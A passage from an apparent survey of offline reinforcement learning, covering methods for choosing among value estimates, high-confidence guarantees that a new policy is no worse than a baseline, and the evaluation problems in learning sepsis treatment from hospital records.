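$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

An analyst can therefore look for the candidate that violates this equation least, without estimating the value of any policy. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}$ be the smallest average squared residual among the candidates, and $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ the error in estimating which candidate has it. Liu and colleagues show that the chosen policy then loses at most

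$$2H\sqrt{C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{sub}} + \varepsilon_{\text{est}})}$$

compared with the best candidate. The coefficient $C$ has to cover the visits of an optimal policy as well as those of every candidate, whereas FQE needs coverage only for the candidates.

More data reduces $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ but not $\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}$. With 20 steps, $C = 4$ and a best candidate whose residuals are typically 0.01, the bound never falls below 0.8, however much data there is. The Q-function with the smallest residual also may not give the best policy. For example, $100\,Q^*$ has a huge residual but gives an optimal policy because it ranks all actions correctly. The method would instead select $Q^*$ plus a little noise, which may rank some actions wrongly.

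If the conditions hold, this approach can need much less data than FQE. That is most likely when the next state is certain, so that the squared TD error can serve as the score. In other systems, an extra regression has to remove its variance term. *Supervised Bellman Validation* (2023) fits a network to the targets $r + \gamma\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ and measures how far the candidate is from the network's predictions. Liu and colleagues instead train a network $g(s,a)$ to predict the candidate's TD error $\delta$, and estimate the squared residual as the average of

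$$2\,g(s,a)\,\delta - g(s,a)^2$$

In the two-outcome system, the true values give TD errors of +1 and −1 equally often at the start. The best prediction of the error is therefore 0, and so is the estimated residual. The wrong values give a TD error of −½ at A and +½ at B every time. The network can learn to predict these errors, so the estimate is $2 \times ¼ - ¼ = ¼$.

The targets of this regression stay fixed, so evaluators can choose the network's size using ordinary held-out data. This removes the circularity for this one step but requires the stricter conditions. Predicting the TD error also has an advantage over predicting the whole target, because a nearly correct candidate has residuals near zero everywhere, which a small network can fit. In four simple control problems, the method of Liu and colleagues needed less data than Supervised Bellman Validation.

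Compared with FQE, the residual method often did better with few episodes, and in a pole-balancing task it improved when the log included near-optimal behaviour. FQE sometimes failed because it greatly overestimated one candidate, while the residual method sometimes failed because it chose a Q-function that had a small residual but was still far from optimal. Using FQE to pick ten candidates and the residual to choose among them worked more consistently than either method alone.

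That advantage disappeared on Atari games. Liu and colleagues split a million recorded steps from Breakout or Seaquest in half, training candidates with CQL on one half and using the other for selection. None of the methods consistently beat a random choice. On Breakout, the residual method tended to pick Q-functions from early in training, probably because their values, and therefore their residuals, were still small. In a related test with 90 policies per game, the Kendall rank correlation between FQE's estimates and true performance was 0.12 on Seaquest and 0.02 on Breakout. A correlation of 0.02 means FQE put about 51% of pairs in the right order. The calculation pooled estimates from five evaluation datasets, so differences between datasets may have lowered the correlations.

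### Grouping rows with the candidates' own values

The batch value-function tournament (BVFT), which Xie and Jiang proposed in 2021, removes the variance term without a separate network. To test a candidate $Q_1$ against another candidate $Q_2$, it sorts the recorded rows into groups on which both functions are roughly constant. It then averages the targets $r + \gamma\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')$ within each group and measures how far $Q_1$ is from those averages. It repeats this with every other candidate, takes the largest distance as $Q_1$'s score, and selects the candidate with the lowest score.

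A group combines many rows with different outcomes, which makes up for the missing second draw of the next state. If either of the two functions is the true $Q^*$, then $Q^*$ is constant within each group, so averaging does not distort it. The number of groups depends only on how finely the method rounds the Q-values. With 50 levels for each function, there are at most 2,500 groups, however many sensors the building has.

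The level of rounding must also be chosen. If it is too fine, every row has its own group and the score becomes the squared TD error again, including the variance. If it is too coarse, the groups mix situations with different values. Both mistakes tend to raise the score, so Zhang and Jiang try several levels and keep the one with the lowest score. On Atari games, their version sometimes needed only a twentieth as much data as selection by FQE.

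They found that BVFT almost always beat squared TD error by a wide margin. Liu and colleagues, using a modified version of the same code, found that the two performed almost equally in three of four control problems, probably because the rounding was too fine. Choosing the rounding automatically may therefore be less dependable than the earlier results suggest. BVFT also requires a candidate close to $Q^*$ and stronger coverage than the regression methods, and its computation grows with the square of the number of candidates.

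For continuous actions, the Q-function from training often estimates its own policy's returns poorly. Zhang and Jiang therefore refit each policy's Q-function with several evaluators and use a variant of the tournament to choose among the results. This variant can also be used to choose FQE's settings.

### Pairwise Bellman validation

Two newer tournaments address that last task directly. They choose among several estimates of the *same* policy's Q-function, for example from FQE with fifteen different settings. The engineer can run such a tournament for each of her controllers, then compare the controllers using the winning estimates.

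Both methods rely on the fact that the true Q-function's TD error averages zero at every state and action, so the average is still zero after multiplying the error by any function of the state and action. The noise averages out because the error is not squared. LSTD-Tournament, which Pai Liu and others introduced in 2025, multiplies each candidate's TD error by the Q-values of every candidate in turn and averages each product. It selects the candidate whose largest average, ignoring the sign, is smallest. According to van der Laan and colleagues, LSTD-Tournament's guarantee weakens when two candidates are nearly identical, as versions of FQE with similar learning rates often are.

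Their own method, pairwise Bellman validation, multiplies the TD error by the *difference* between the candidate and a rival. With $h_{ij} = Q_i - Q_j$ and $\delta_i$ for the TD error of candidate $i$, the score against rival $j$ on $n$ held-out rows is

$$S_{ij} = \left|\frac1n\sum h_{ij}(s,a)\,\delta_i\right| - \frac14\left|\frac1n\sum h_{ij}(s,a)\big(h_{ij}(s,a) - \gamma\,h_{ij}(s',\pi)\big)\right|$$

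The method compares each candidate with every other candidate and with a function that is zero everywhere, which cannot itself be selected. It then selects the candidate whose highest score across these comparisons is lowest.

If the rival is the true Q-function, $h_{ij}$ equals the candidate's error, so the test gives the most weight to the rows where the candidate is most wrong. Since nobody knows which rival is closest to the truth, the method takes the candidate's worst score across all of them.

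Here is the calculation for the two-outcome system, without the penalty. Each cell multiplies the difference from the rival by the TD error.

| | True values (0, +1, −1) | Wrong values (0, +½, −½) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 × (±1) = 0 | 0 × (±½) = 0 |
| At A | ½ × 0 = 0 | −½ × −½ = ¼ |
| At B | −½ × 0 = 0 | ½ × ½ = ¼ |
| **Per episode** | **0** | **¼** |

The true values now rank first, whereas squared TD error ranked them second, with a score of 1 against ½ for the wrong values. In this example the difference at the start is zero, so the noise there drops out of every episode. If the difference were nonzero, the errors of +1 and −1 would still cancel over many episodes. Including the penalty changes the scores to 0 and 3/16 but not their order.

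The penalty matters when no candidate is exactly right, because even the best one then has some residual, and comparing it with an absurd rival can inflate its score. Suppose decisions are one-step ($\gamma = 0$) and a good candidate has a residual of 0.1 everywhere. A rival that differs from it by 10 everywhere would give it a score of 1 without the penalty, but $1 - 25 = -24$ with the penalty. Because the penalty grows with the square of the difference, this candidate's score can't exceed 0.01 against any rival.

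### What the guarantee requires

Van der Laan and colleagues bound the error of the selected Q-function by the sum of the best candidate's error, a multiple of that candidate's Bellman residual, and a sampling term. The sampling term shrinks with more held-out data and grows only slowly with the number of candidates. Records taken close together in time carry less information than independent ones, so a year of five-minute readings, about 105,000 rows, may be only as informative as a far smaller number of independent records.

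The bound also requires a *coercivity* condition. For every difference $h$ between the best candidate and another candidate, the absolute value of the average of $h(s,a)\big(h(s,a) - \gamma h(s',\pi)\big)$ must be at least $\kappa$ times the average of $h^2$, for some fixed $\kappa > 0$. A small $\kappa$ makes the bound loose. The condition holds if the target policy produced the log and the system had reached a steady state, but it can fail if a different policy produced the log.

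The two-state example in which FQE diverged shows such a failure. There $\kappa = |5 - 6\gamma|/5$, which is about 0.19 at $\gamma = 0.99$ but zero at $\gamma = 5/6$. At $\gamma = 5/6$, every candidate in the class scores zero, so the tournament cannot distinguish correct values from incorrect ones. LSTDQ also fails there.

Weighting each row by the visit ratio $\omega$ removes this condition, because it makes the rows resemble the target policy's visits. But it requires estimating the ratio and choosing among the estimates. Van der Laan and colleagues designed another tournament for that choice, which requires coverage and bounded ratios but not coercivity. They also recommend discarding ratios with a very low effective sample size and flattening the selected ratio by raising it to the power $1/T$. This adds $T$ as a setting to choose. They tried $T = 2$ and $T = 5$, and which worked better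 depended on the robot and the amount of data.

### Results on simulated robots

Van der Laan and colleagues compared the selection methods on Hopper with changed gravity or added randomness in its movements, and on policies from the deep OPE benchmark. The Hopper candidates were Q-functions computed from differently configured simulators, with 15 to choose from in the main and poor-coverage settings and five in the model-based ones. For deep OPE, the team fitted 60 versions of FQE for each of 220 combinations of robot, log and policy. The table gives the average error of the selected value estimate with about 3,200 held-out steps. Hopper errors are in units of return, and deep OPE errors are fractions of the gap between the best and worst policies for that robot.

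| Selection method | Hopper, main | Hopper, poor coverage | Hopper, model-based | Deep OPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise validation | 1.78 | 5.26 | 1.25 | 0.599 |
| Pairwise, weighted ($T = 5$) | 2.31 | 5.25 | 1.61 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 1.36 | 0.597 |
| LSTD-Tournament, unnormalised | 2.46 | 6.50 | 1.89 | 0.587 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 2.56 | 0.733 |

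All the tournaments clearly beat squared TD error. The advantage of pairwise validation over LSTD-Tournament is less certain. On the main Hopper settings, the 95% intervals for this advantage exclude zero against both versions of LSTD-Tournament, though only just against the normalised one. When coverage is poor, pairwise validation's lead over the unnormalised version could be due to chance.

The deep OPE results are discouraging for every method. An average error of about 0.6 is more than half the gap between the best and the worst policy, so such estimates would rank the policies poorly unless the errors were similar for all of them. These averages do not show whether the tournaments missed an accurate version of FQE among the 60.

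When the team instead collected logs by running a randomly chosen benchmark policy in each episode, the log always included some episodes from the target policy, and weighting gave lower average errors than the unweighted method. But with only 3,200 held-out steps, the difference could have been due to chance.

### Combining estimators

An analyst can also combine the candidate estimators instead of choosing one. *OPERA* (2024) estimates a policy's value with a weighted combination of several estimators, which can reduce error. For example, if two unbiased estimates have independent errors with standard deviations of 10 and 20, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 minimise the expected squared error. The combined estimate then has a standard deviation of 8.9, slightly lower than that of the more precise estimate alone.

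When biased estimators are combined in a weighted average, the best weights depend on the biases, which the analyst cannot observe. Resampling the log shows how much each estimate varies but not how biased it is, so an estimator that is consistently 20 units too high looks very reliable. If all the estimators are 20 units too high, every weighted average of them is also 20 units too high.

### Tuning on a model learned from the log

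A *calibration model* is a simulator learned from the log and used only to choose settings. *No More Pesky Hyperparameters* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proposed it for agents that keep learning after deployment, as Luo and colleagues' cooling controller did. An agent learns from scratch in the model with each combination of settings, and the real agent then starts learning with the combination that performed best. The model therefore has to rank settings correctly but doesn't have to produce a good policy.

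For each state and action, their model finds the three most similar pairs in the log, picks one at random with a preference for closer ones, and returns the reward and next state recorded after it. The agent therefore reaches only recorded states, so errors cannot build up into impossible ones. If no recorded pair is close enough, the episode ends with the lowest return in the log.

On two small control problems, choosing an online learning agent's settings from a log of 5,000 steps gave the same settings as testing every combination in the real environment. A policy trained offline on the same log usually did worse than an agent that learned online with randomly chosen settings. In one of the problems, a swinging two-link arm called Acrobot, the settings chosen from the log still worked after Zhao and colleagues doubled the length and mass of the first link, but fixed policies did badly.

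The theory is much weaker than these results. The bound on the loss includes the term $\varepsilon_p r_{\max} T^2$, where $\varepsilon_p$ is the model's error in its transition probabilities, $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, and $T$ is the number of steps in the whole learning period. With an error of 0.001 and 15,000 steps, that term is 225,000 times the largest reward, while the most any agent could earn is 15,000 times that reward.

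The method failed on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. A log from a near-optimal policy contains almost no falls, so the pole never fell in the resulting model, and nearly all settings looked excellent. Records from a well-run building could cause the same problem. If the operator never let the rooms overheat, a model built from her records would have no overheated rooms, and a controller that would overheat them in practice would look as good as one that wouldn't.

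### What a better choice cannot fix

None of these methods can make up for missing coverage. In the earlier example, the two buildings differ only at 44°F. A controller that always chooses 44°F has a different correct Q-function in each building, but both functions have a Bellman residual of zero on the log. Regression and the tournaments would therefore score both as perfect, even though one is wrong for the actual building.

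Winning a tournament also doesn't mean that a Q-function is accurate, since some candidate always wins. If every version of FQE lacks the same sensor reading, the winner lacks it too. A wider range of candidates helps, and going from 15 to 60 raises the sampling term in the bound for pairwise validation by only about 8% at a 5% risk of failure. The engineer gains more from adding Q-functions that use a longer history of readings, or that come from a learned model, than from trying 45 more learning rates.

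## Can the data guarantee that a new policy is no worse than the current one?

Even a better estimator can give the owner a wrong estimate. Before she replaces an operator who does the job well, she may prefer a weaker claim that she can rely on, such as a guarantee that the new controller is no worse than the operator.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned this into a precise requirement. The user chooses a baseline $\rho_-$, such as the current policy's value, and an acceptable risk $\delta$, such as 5%. The procedure must then satisfy

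$$\Pr\big(\text{it returns a policy whose value is below } \rho_-\big) \le \delta$$

The procedure may also return "no solution found", in which case the owner keeps the current policy. The guarantee depends on this option, because some logs contain almost no evidence about any better policy. A procedure that always returned this result would meet the requirement, so a useful one must also find improvements where they exist.

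The 95% probability describes the procedure, averaged over all the logs the operator might have produced. It does not mean that 95% of approved policies are good. If an engineer submits only bad policies, up to 5% of them will pass, and all the approved policies will be bad.

### Choose on one part of the log, test on the other

The procedure has four steps:

1. Put a fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
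2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate policy.
3. From the test set, compute a lower confidence bound, a number that is below the candidate's true value with probability at least $1-\delta$.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least $\rho_-$. Otherwise, answer "no solution found".

Any algorithm can produce the candidate policy. The guarantee holds even if its Q-function badly overestimates returns, because the test episodes were not used to choose the candidate.

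Thomas and colleagues use the training set to predict the lower bound that each policy would get on the test set. Among the policies they expect to pass, they choose the one with the highest estimated value as the candidate. With few episodes, this search tends to find a policy that looks certain to pass but then fails. To limit this, they search only among mixtures that take the new policy's action with probability $\alpha$ and the old policy's otherwise, and set $\alpha$ by cross-validation.

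### How wide the margin is

The lower bound is an average minus a safety margin. Importance sampling gives each test episode a score $X_i$, its return multiplied by its weight, and the expected score is the candidate's value. If the analyst rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, and no score can exceed $b$, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi) \ge \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n X_i - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

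With 1,000 test episodes, $\delta = 0.05$ and $b = 1$, the margin is $\sqrt{3.0/2000} \approx 0.04$, or about 31 kWh a day if daily energy use lies between 600 and 1,400 kWh. But $b = 1$ assumes that the returns come from the policy being evaluated and need no reweighting. If the importance weights can reach 50, the margin is about 1.9, which makes the bound uninformative because all values lie between 0 and 1. In the earlier 20-step example, where weights could reach about 127,000, a margin of 0.05 would require about ten trillion episodes.

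A thousand daily episodes from a building take almost three years to record, and the inequality assumes that they are independent, but days in the same heatwave are related. The operator's value is also an estimate. If the analyst has 1,000 unweighted returns for each policy and allows a 2.5% risk of error for each, the new controller's average has to exceed the operator's by about 0.086 to show that it is no worse.

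The bound still holds if the operator never took some action that the new policy would take, although the procedure will usually find no solution. Importance sampling leaves out the episodes that contain the missing action, and since no score is negative, this can only lower the expected estimate. Errors in estimated action probabilities, however, can raise the bound as well as lower it.

### Testing many policies

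Suppose the engineer skips the split and tests 100 controllers on the same episodes. If all of them were slightly worse than the operator and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 99.4% of the time.

The simplest correction divides the risk among the tests. Each controller has to pass at $\delta = 0.05/100$, which widens the first margin from 0.04 to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(100/0.05)}{2 \times 1000}} \approx 0.06$$

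The required margin grows slowly with the number of policies, and a million policies would need a margin of only about 0.09. But the engineer must choose all the policies before she sees any test results. If she adjusts a controller after it fails and tests it again on the same data, it is unclear how many policies she has implicitly tried. Thomas and colleagues test only one candidate, so they don't need to correct for multiple tests.

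Repeating the whole procedure as new data arrive also increases the risk of accepting a bad policy. The 2015 paper stated that the risk of ever doing so over $k$ rounds was at most $2\delta$. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to $k\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything, unless the user makes each test stricter.

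### Tighter bounds

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the largest possible score, even if scores near it almost never occur. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), the same three researchers derived a bound that depends on the scores in the log instead. They replace every score above some cap $c$ with $c$, so that $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$. Capping can only lower the expected score, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. With $\hat\sigma^2$ for the sample variance of the capped scores, the bound is

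$$V(\pi) \ge \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n Y_i - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} - \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

The cap is now divided by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$. A high cap makes the middle term large, while a low cap reduces the average too much, so the cap is chosen using a separate twentieth of the episodes.

One experiment compared four bounds using 100,000 episodes, each 20 steps long, of a simulated car that must build up momentum to climb a hill. The largest possible score was over a billion, but the largest observed was about 316 and the average was 0.191.

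| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein, which also uses the observed variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson, which uses the whole observed distribution | 0.055 |
| Capped empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |

The best cap was around 100, which makes the middle term only about 0.009. With 1,000 episodes, the same cap would make that term 0.86, so the cap would have to be much lower. Even this bound therefore needs far more data than many owners have. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) cites robotics as a field where such bounds need too much data to be usable.

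### What the bootstrap gives up

The bootstrap replaces the worst-case margin with an estimate of how much the average varies. The analyst draws $n$ scores at random from the $n$ test scores, with replacement, and computes their average. She repeats this 2,000 times and sorts the averages. In the simplest version, the 100th lowest is the 95% lower bound.

Thomas and colleagues tested a refined version on artificial data from a skewed distribution, with 20 to 2,000 samples. The bound exceeded the true mean about 5% of the time, as intended. Their capped bound never did so in 100,000 trials, which shows how cautious it is. A bound based on Student's t-test was too cautious with small samples, but its error rate approached 5% as the sample size grew. However, the artificial distribution was much less extreme than the distribution of importance weights over long episodes.

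The bootstrap does not guarantee a valid lower bound from a log of limited size, because it cannot draw an outcome that the log does not contain. Suppose a policy scores 1 on most days and 0 on one day in 500. About two thirds of 200-day records contain no bad day. Every resample of such a record averages 1, so the 95% lower bound is 1, above the true value of 0.998. The bound is therefore wrong about two thirds of the time instead of 5%. Hoeffding's inequality would give 0.91 for the same record, because it allows for outcomes missing from the log. Thomas and colleagues call procedures based on the bootstrap or the t-test "semi-safe", because they rely on an assumption that is false but often reasonable.

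*Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor, 2024) tested how often bootstrap bounds detect that a new policy really is better. In each of ten rounds, the experiment trained a policy on a growing set of episodes and used new test episodes to compute a 95% lower bound. Each round added 20 training and 280 test episodes for the hill-climbing car, and 100 training and 400 test episodes for a pendulum.

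Several of the learned policies were better than the policy that produced the data. Weighted importance sampling never detected this on either task, but bounds from a learned model and from the weighted doubly robust estimator did. For one algorithm on the car task, both methods detected the improvement by the fourth round. Their bounds were on average about 8 and 6 points from the true value, respectively, compared with 49 for importance sampling.

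These two systems are easy to model, which favours the estimators that did well. Resampling also does not reveal a model's bias. Abdelwahed and colleagues used new test episodes in every round to avoid overfitting to the test, but the chances of error still add up. By the corrected formula, ten rounds at 5% each allow up to a 50% risk of approving a bad policy at least once. On hospital records of sepsis patients, where nobody knows the true values, they reused one test set for all the rounds. Only one of the three bounds, the doubly robust one, eventually rated the new policy above the clinicians.

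### Keep the old policy where the data are thin

The split-and-test procedure accepts or rejects a whole policy, whereas *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) proposes a method that decides action by action. ("Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not resampling.) The analyst counts how often each action occurs in each state and calls a state-action pair *uncertain* if its count is below a threshold $N_{\min}$. The new policy must give every uncertain action the same probability as the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ did, but it can move the remaining probability to the best of the well-recorded actions.

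With $U(s)$ for the uncertain actions in state $s$, the value of a state during training is

$$V(s) = \sum_{a\in U(s)} \pi_\beta(a|s)\,Q(s,a) + \Big(\sum_{a\notin U(s)}\pi_\beta(a|s)\Big)\max_{a\notin U(s)} Q(s,a)$$

Ordinary Q-learning would instead take the maximum over all the actions.

Take one kind of hot afternoon in the cooling log, with a threshold of 50 rows, and ignore later effects:

| Water target | Operator's choice | Rows | Average energy used | New policy |
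|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42°F | 60% | 600 | 40 kWh | 0% |
| 43°F | 39% | 390 | 38 kWh | 99% |
| 44°F | 1% | 10 | 30 kWh | 1% |

An unconstrained policy would always choose 44°F based on ten rows of data. The constrained policy leaves that setting at 1% and moves the 60% from 42°F to 43°F, for an estimated saving of $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ kWh. If 44°F really uses 50 kWh, the difference between the constrained and current policies is still 1.2 kWh, because both choose 44°F equally often.

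The uncertain action cancels out, so the only remaining errors are in the averages for the two well-recorded settings, 42°F and 43°F. Suppose readings at the same setting are independent and vary within a range of 10 kWh. By Hoeffding's inequality, we can then be 95% confident that the 42°F average is within about 0.60 kWh of the truth and the 43°F average is within about 0.75 kWh. Together these errors are at most about 1.35 kWh, so with the same confidence the new policy saves at least $0.6 \times (2 - 1.35) \approx 0.4$ kWh.

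Over many steps, the guarantee has a similar form. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's value falls below the baseline's by no more than a tolerance minus the improvement predicted from the log. The tolerance is of the order of

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{|S| + \log(|S||A|/\delta)}{N_{\min}}}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states and $\gamma = 0.9$, a tolerance of 1% of $V_{\max}$ would take on the order of 100 million records of each pair. A practical threshold is far lower, so its safety depends on experience with similar problems more than on the theorem.

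*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaced the sharp threshold with a limit on how far the new policy may move from the old one, which tightens as uncertainty grows. It reports a significant improvement over earlier safe methods. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) extended the guarantee to cases where the old policy must be estimated from the data, such as when it was a human operator's, and found little loss of performance.

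The method can change the policy only in states where the old policy took more than one action. The rule program in Luo and colleagues' buildings is deterministic, so each state has one recorded action and the method would return the same program. Counting visits to each state is also difficult with 50 continuous sensor readings, because no exact state recurs. The analyst must decide which states are similar enough to count together, and the guarantee depends on that decision.

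### Certifying the training data

Some methods certify a policy's training data instead of the policy itself. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) considers systems where each episode has a safety cost, such as time spent near hazards, and a budget for that cost. The method trains a network on comparisons of short clips to predict which situations look safer, then uses the network to score every recorded episode. It keeps the episodes that score above some threshold and trains a policy to imitate them.

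To set the threshold, someone judges whether each of 200 randomly chosen episodes exceeded its budget. An exact statistical test then checks whether too many of the selected episodes are unsafe. The main experiments allowed at most 25% unsafe episodes, with a 10% risk of a false certificate. The test starts with the top 15% of scores, which should include about 30 of the 200 judged episodes. In a large log, it certifies that selection if at most 4 of the 30 were over budget. It then tries progressively lower thresholds until one fails. If the first and strictest threshold fails, the method returns a cautious selection labelled as uncertified.

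The certificate is *distribution-free*, meaning it does not assume any particular distribution of costs. It requires only that the judged episodes are a random sample and the judgements are correct. A poor score leads to more refusals but does not invalidate the certificate.

The method certified a selection on four of fifteen simulated tasks. The cloned policies kept their average cost within budget on twelve, including many where the method had not certified a selection. But on a simulated swimmer, where only 14.5% of the selected episodes were over budget, the policy cloned from them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Haroon and Fleming state that they certify the training set, not the policy. A certificate for the data doesn't limit cloning errors, which Ross and Bagnell showed can compound.

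Their experiments also show why a 10% risk does not mean that 90% of certificates are right. They repeated the random choice of 200 episodes 2,000 times for each trained scorer. On one navigation task, about 65% of the draws led to a certificate, and 7% of those certificates were false. On a harder one, only 5% led to a certificate, and all of them were false. The guarantee held in both cases, because it limits the chance of issuing a false certificate at all. Once a certificate exists, the chance that it is false is at most

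$$\frac{\delta}{\Pr(\text{certify})}$$

which is 15% for the first task and uninformative for the second. The same reasoning applies to any procedure that can answer "no solution found". An approval means less if the procedure would rarely have approved anything in similar circumstances.

### When the average is safe but many episodes are not

A policy's value is an average over episodes, so a guarantee about it allows some bad episodes if others make up for them. Suppose the budget is 25 per day. A controller with a cost of 0 on nine days out of ten and 150 on the tenth averages 15, which is within the budget, even though the cost on the tenth day is six times the budget.

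Haroon and Fleming ran the cloned policies in simulation to measure how often episodes went over budget. Pooled over the fifteen tasks, and with 90% confidence, at most 22.4% of episodes did so with their method, compared with at most 62.7% when cloning the whole dataset and at most 24.3% when cloning only the recorded episodes that had stayed within budget.

These pooled figures include the tasks where the average was also unsafe, but the problem also occurs where the average was within budget. On one navigation task, their method's average cost was 20.8 against a budget of 25, but the upper bound on the share of episodes over budget was 31.8%, which corresponds to an observed share of about 29%. For the policy cloned only from within-budget episodes, the average was 21.4 and the upper bound was 35.0%.

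An evaluator can use the same statistical tools to bound how often a policy produces bad episodes. If she scores each episode 1 when it stays within budget and 0 when it doesn't, the policy's value is its probability of staying within budget, and all the bounds above apply to it. She has to decide in advance what counts as a bad episode, and bounding the rate of rare failures takes a lot of data. Even without importance weights, showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 episodes takes about 3,000 episodes with no failures.

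### Using the lower bound as a training objective

Some researchers want to use training to find policies with high lower bounds. Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hi-CoLA* for buses that follow a fixed route but may detour to pick up passengers on request. They randomly perturbed the existing policy's parameters many times, computed the capped lower bound for each version from the same recorded trips, and trained a network to predict the bound from the parameters. They then adjusted the policy to raise the predicted bound, with $\delta = 0.1$, and stopped before it moved too far from the old one.

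They compared methods in a simulation with five fixed stops and four optional ones, measuring the average number of passengers served per hour over the worst 5% of outcomes. The existing rule served 57.1, their method 63.5 and CQL 62.0. Daedalus, the repeated version of Thomas and colleagues' procedure, reached only 57.5. When they started from a policy that made detours at random instead of the existing rule, their method still reached 63.4, while CQL fell to 55.7.

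The theorem behind Kang and colleagues' lower bound does not support their claim that their updates are certified. It applies to a policy chosen without looking at the test data, but their training searches many policies for the highest bound on that same data. The network's predictions may also be wrong, and the search will tend to find policies whose bounds are too high because of those errors. The paper describes no test of the final policy on separate data. Holding back some of the trips for such a test would restore the guarantee. The good results in the worst 5% of outcomes were measured in a simulator, and a bound on the average would not have guaranteed them.

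### What a valid guarantee still leaves out

Even a correct bound covers only the reward as written. Each constraint the reward leaves out, such as comfort in Luo and colleagues' buildings, would need its own test, with its own share of $\delta$.

The guarantee also assumes that the system has not changed. Thomas and colleagues state that it is only approximate if the process that generates the data is not stationary. Making $\delta$ smaller does not protect against a replaced chiller, because $\delta$ accounts only for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

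Despite these limits and the data it needs, the guarantee is useful because it doesn't rely on the training algorithm or its value estimates being right. In the earlier ranking example, Controller E had the highest estimate but wasted energy. It would pass a valid test on separate data at most one time in 20.

Withholding certification can also be useful. On a simulated one-legged robot with a cost budget of 20, Haroon and Fleming's method did not certify the episodes it had selected, and the policy cloned from them had an average cost of 3. When Haroon and Fleming kept only the half of those episodes with the highest returns, a step that the method allows only after certification, the average cost rose to 82. When coverage is poor, Steier likewise advises waiting for more data before deployment.

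The test's main drawback is that it rejects good policies. Importance sampling missed every improvement in Abdelwahed and colleagues' simulations, and Daedalus raised ridership in the worst outcomes by less than 1%, compared with 11% for another method. An owner with a competent operator loses little by waiting for more data. But if the current policy is harming people, keeping it is not a safe default, and requiring 95% confidence before any change may be too strict.

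## What have attempts to learn sepsis treatment from hospital records shown?

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Intensive-care doctors raise the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that constrict blood vessels), but nobody knows how much of each is best for a given patient. Hospitals hold detailed records of many thousands of these treatments, so researchers have used sepsis as a test case for learning a treatment policy from records alone.

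### How the AI Clinician learned its policy

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a policy on four-fifths of the records from 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital and kept the rest for validation. They then tested the policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals.

They turned each patient's record into a sequence of states, actions and rewards:

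- The state summarises four hours of data on 48 variables, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm assigned each summary to one of 750 groups. A record covers up to 72 hours, or 18 steps.
- The action combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, which gives 25 choices.
- The reward is +100 at the end if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, with $\gamma = 0.99$.

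The team counted how often each action led from one state to another, dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and computed the best policy for the resulting model. They did this 500 times with different clusterings. They estimated each policy's value by weighted importance sampling, used the bootstrap to obtain a 95% lower bound on that value, and kept the policy with the highest bound.

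On the other hospitals' records, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. The paper describes the policy's value as "on average reliably higher than human clinicians". The policy would have given less fluid on average than the clinicians did, but it would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with their 17%.

A rough conversion shows how large that claim is. Records in the Boston data averaged about 14 steps, over which the discount shrinks the final reward to 87% of its size. If a share $m$ of patients dies, the value is therefore about

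$$0.87 \times (100 - 200m)$$

This gives a mortality of about 17% for the clinicians' 56.9, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in those hospitals, and between 1% and 2% for the policy's 84.5. To reach that lower rate, better dosing of two treatments would have to prevent about nine in ten deaths, which is hard to believe.

### How few patients support the estimate

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), co-written by three of the AI Clinician's developers, had described the main problem a few months earlier. The team trained a similar policy, also with 750 states and 25 actions, and looked at which patients determined its estimated value. Of the 3,855 patients in the test set, an average of only 25 had received exactly the recommended treatment at every step, and all the others had a weight of zero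 in the estimate.

Those 25 patients also had unusually short records, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients, because a policy has fewer chances to disagree with the doctors in a short record. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

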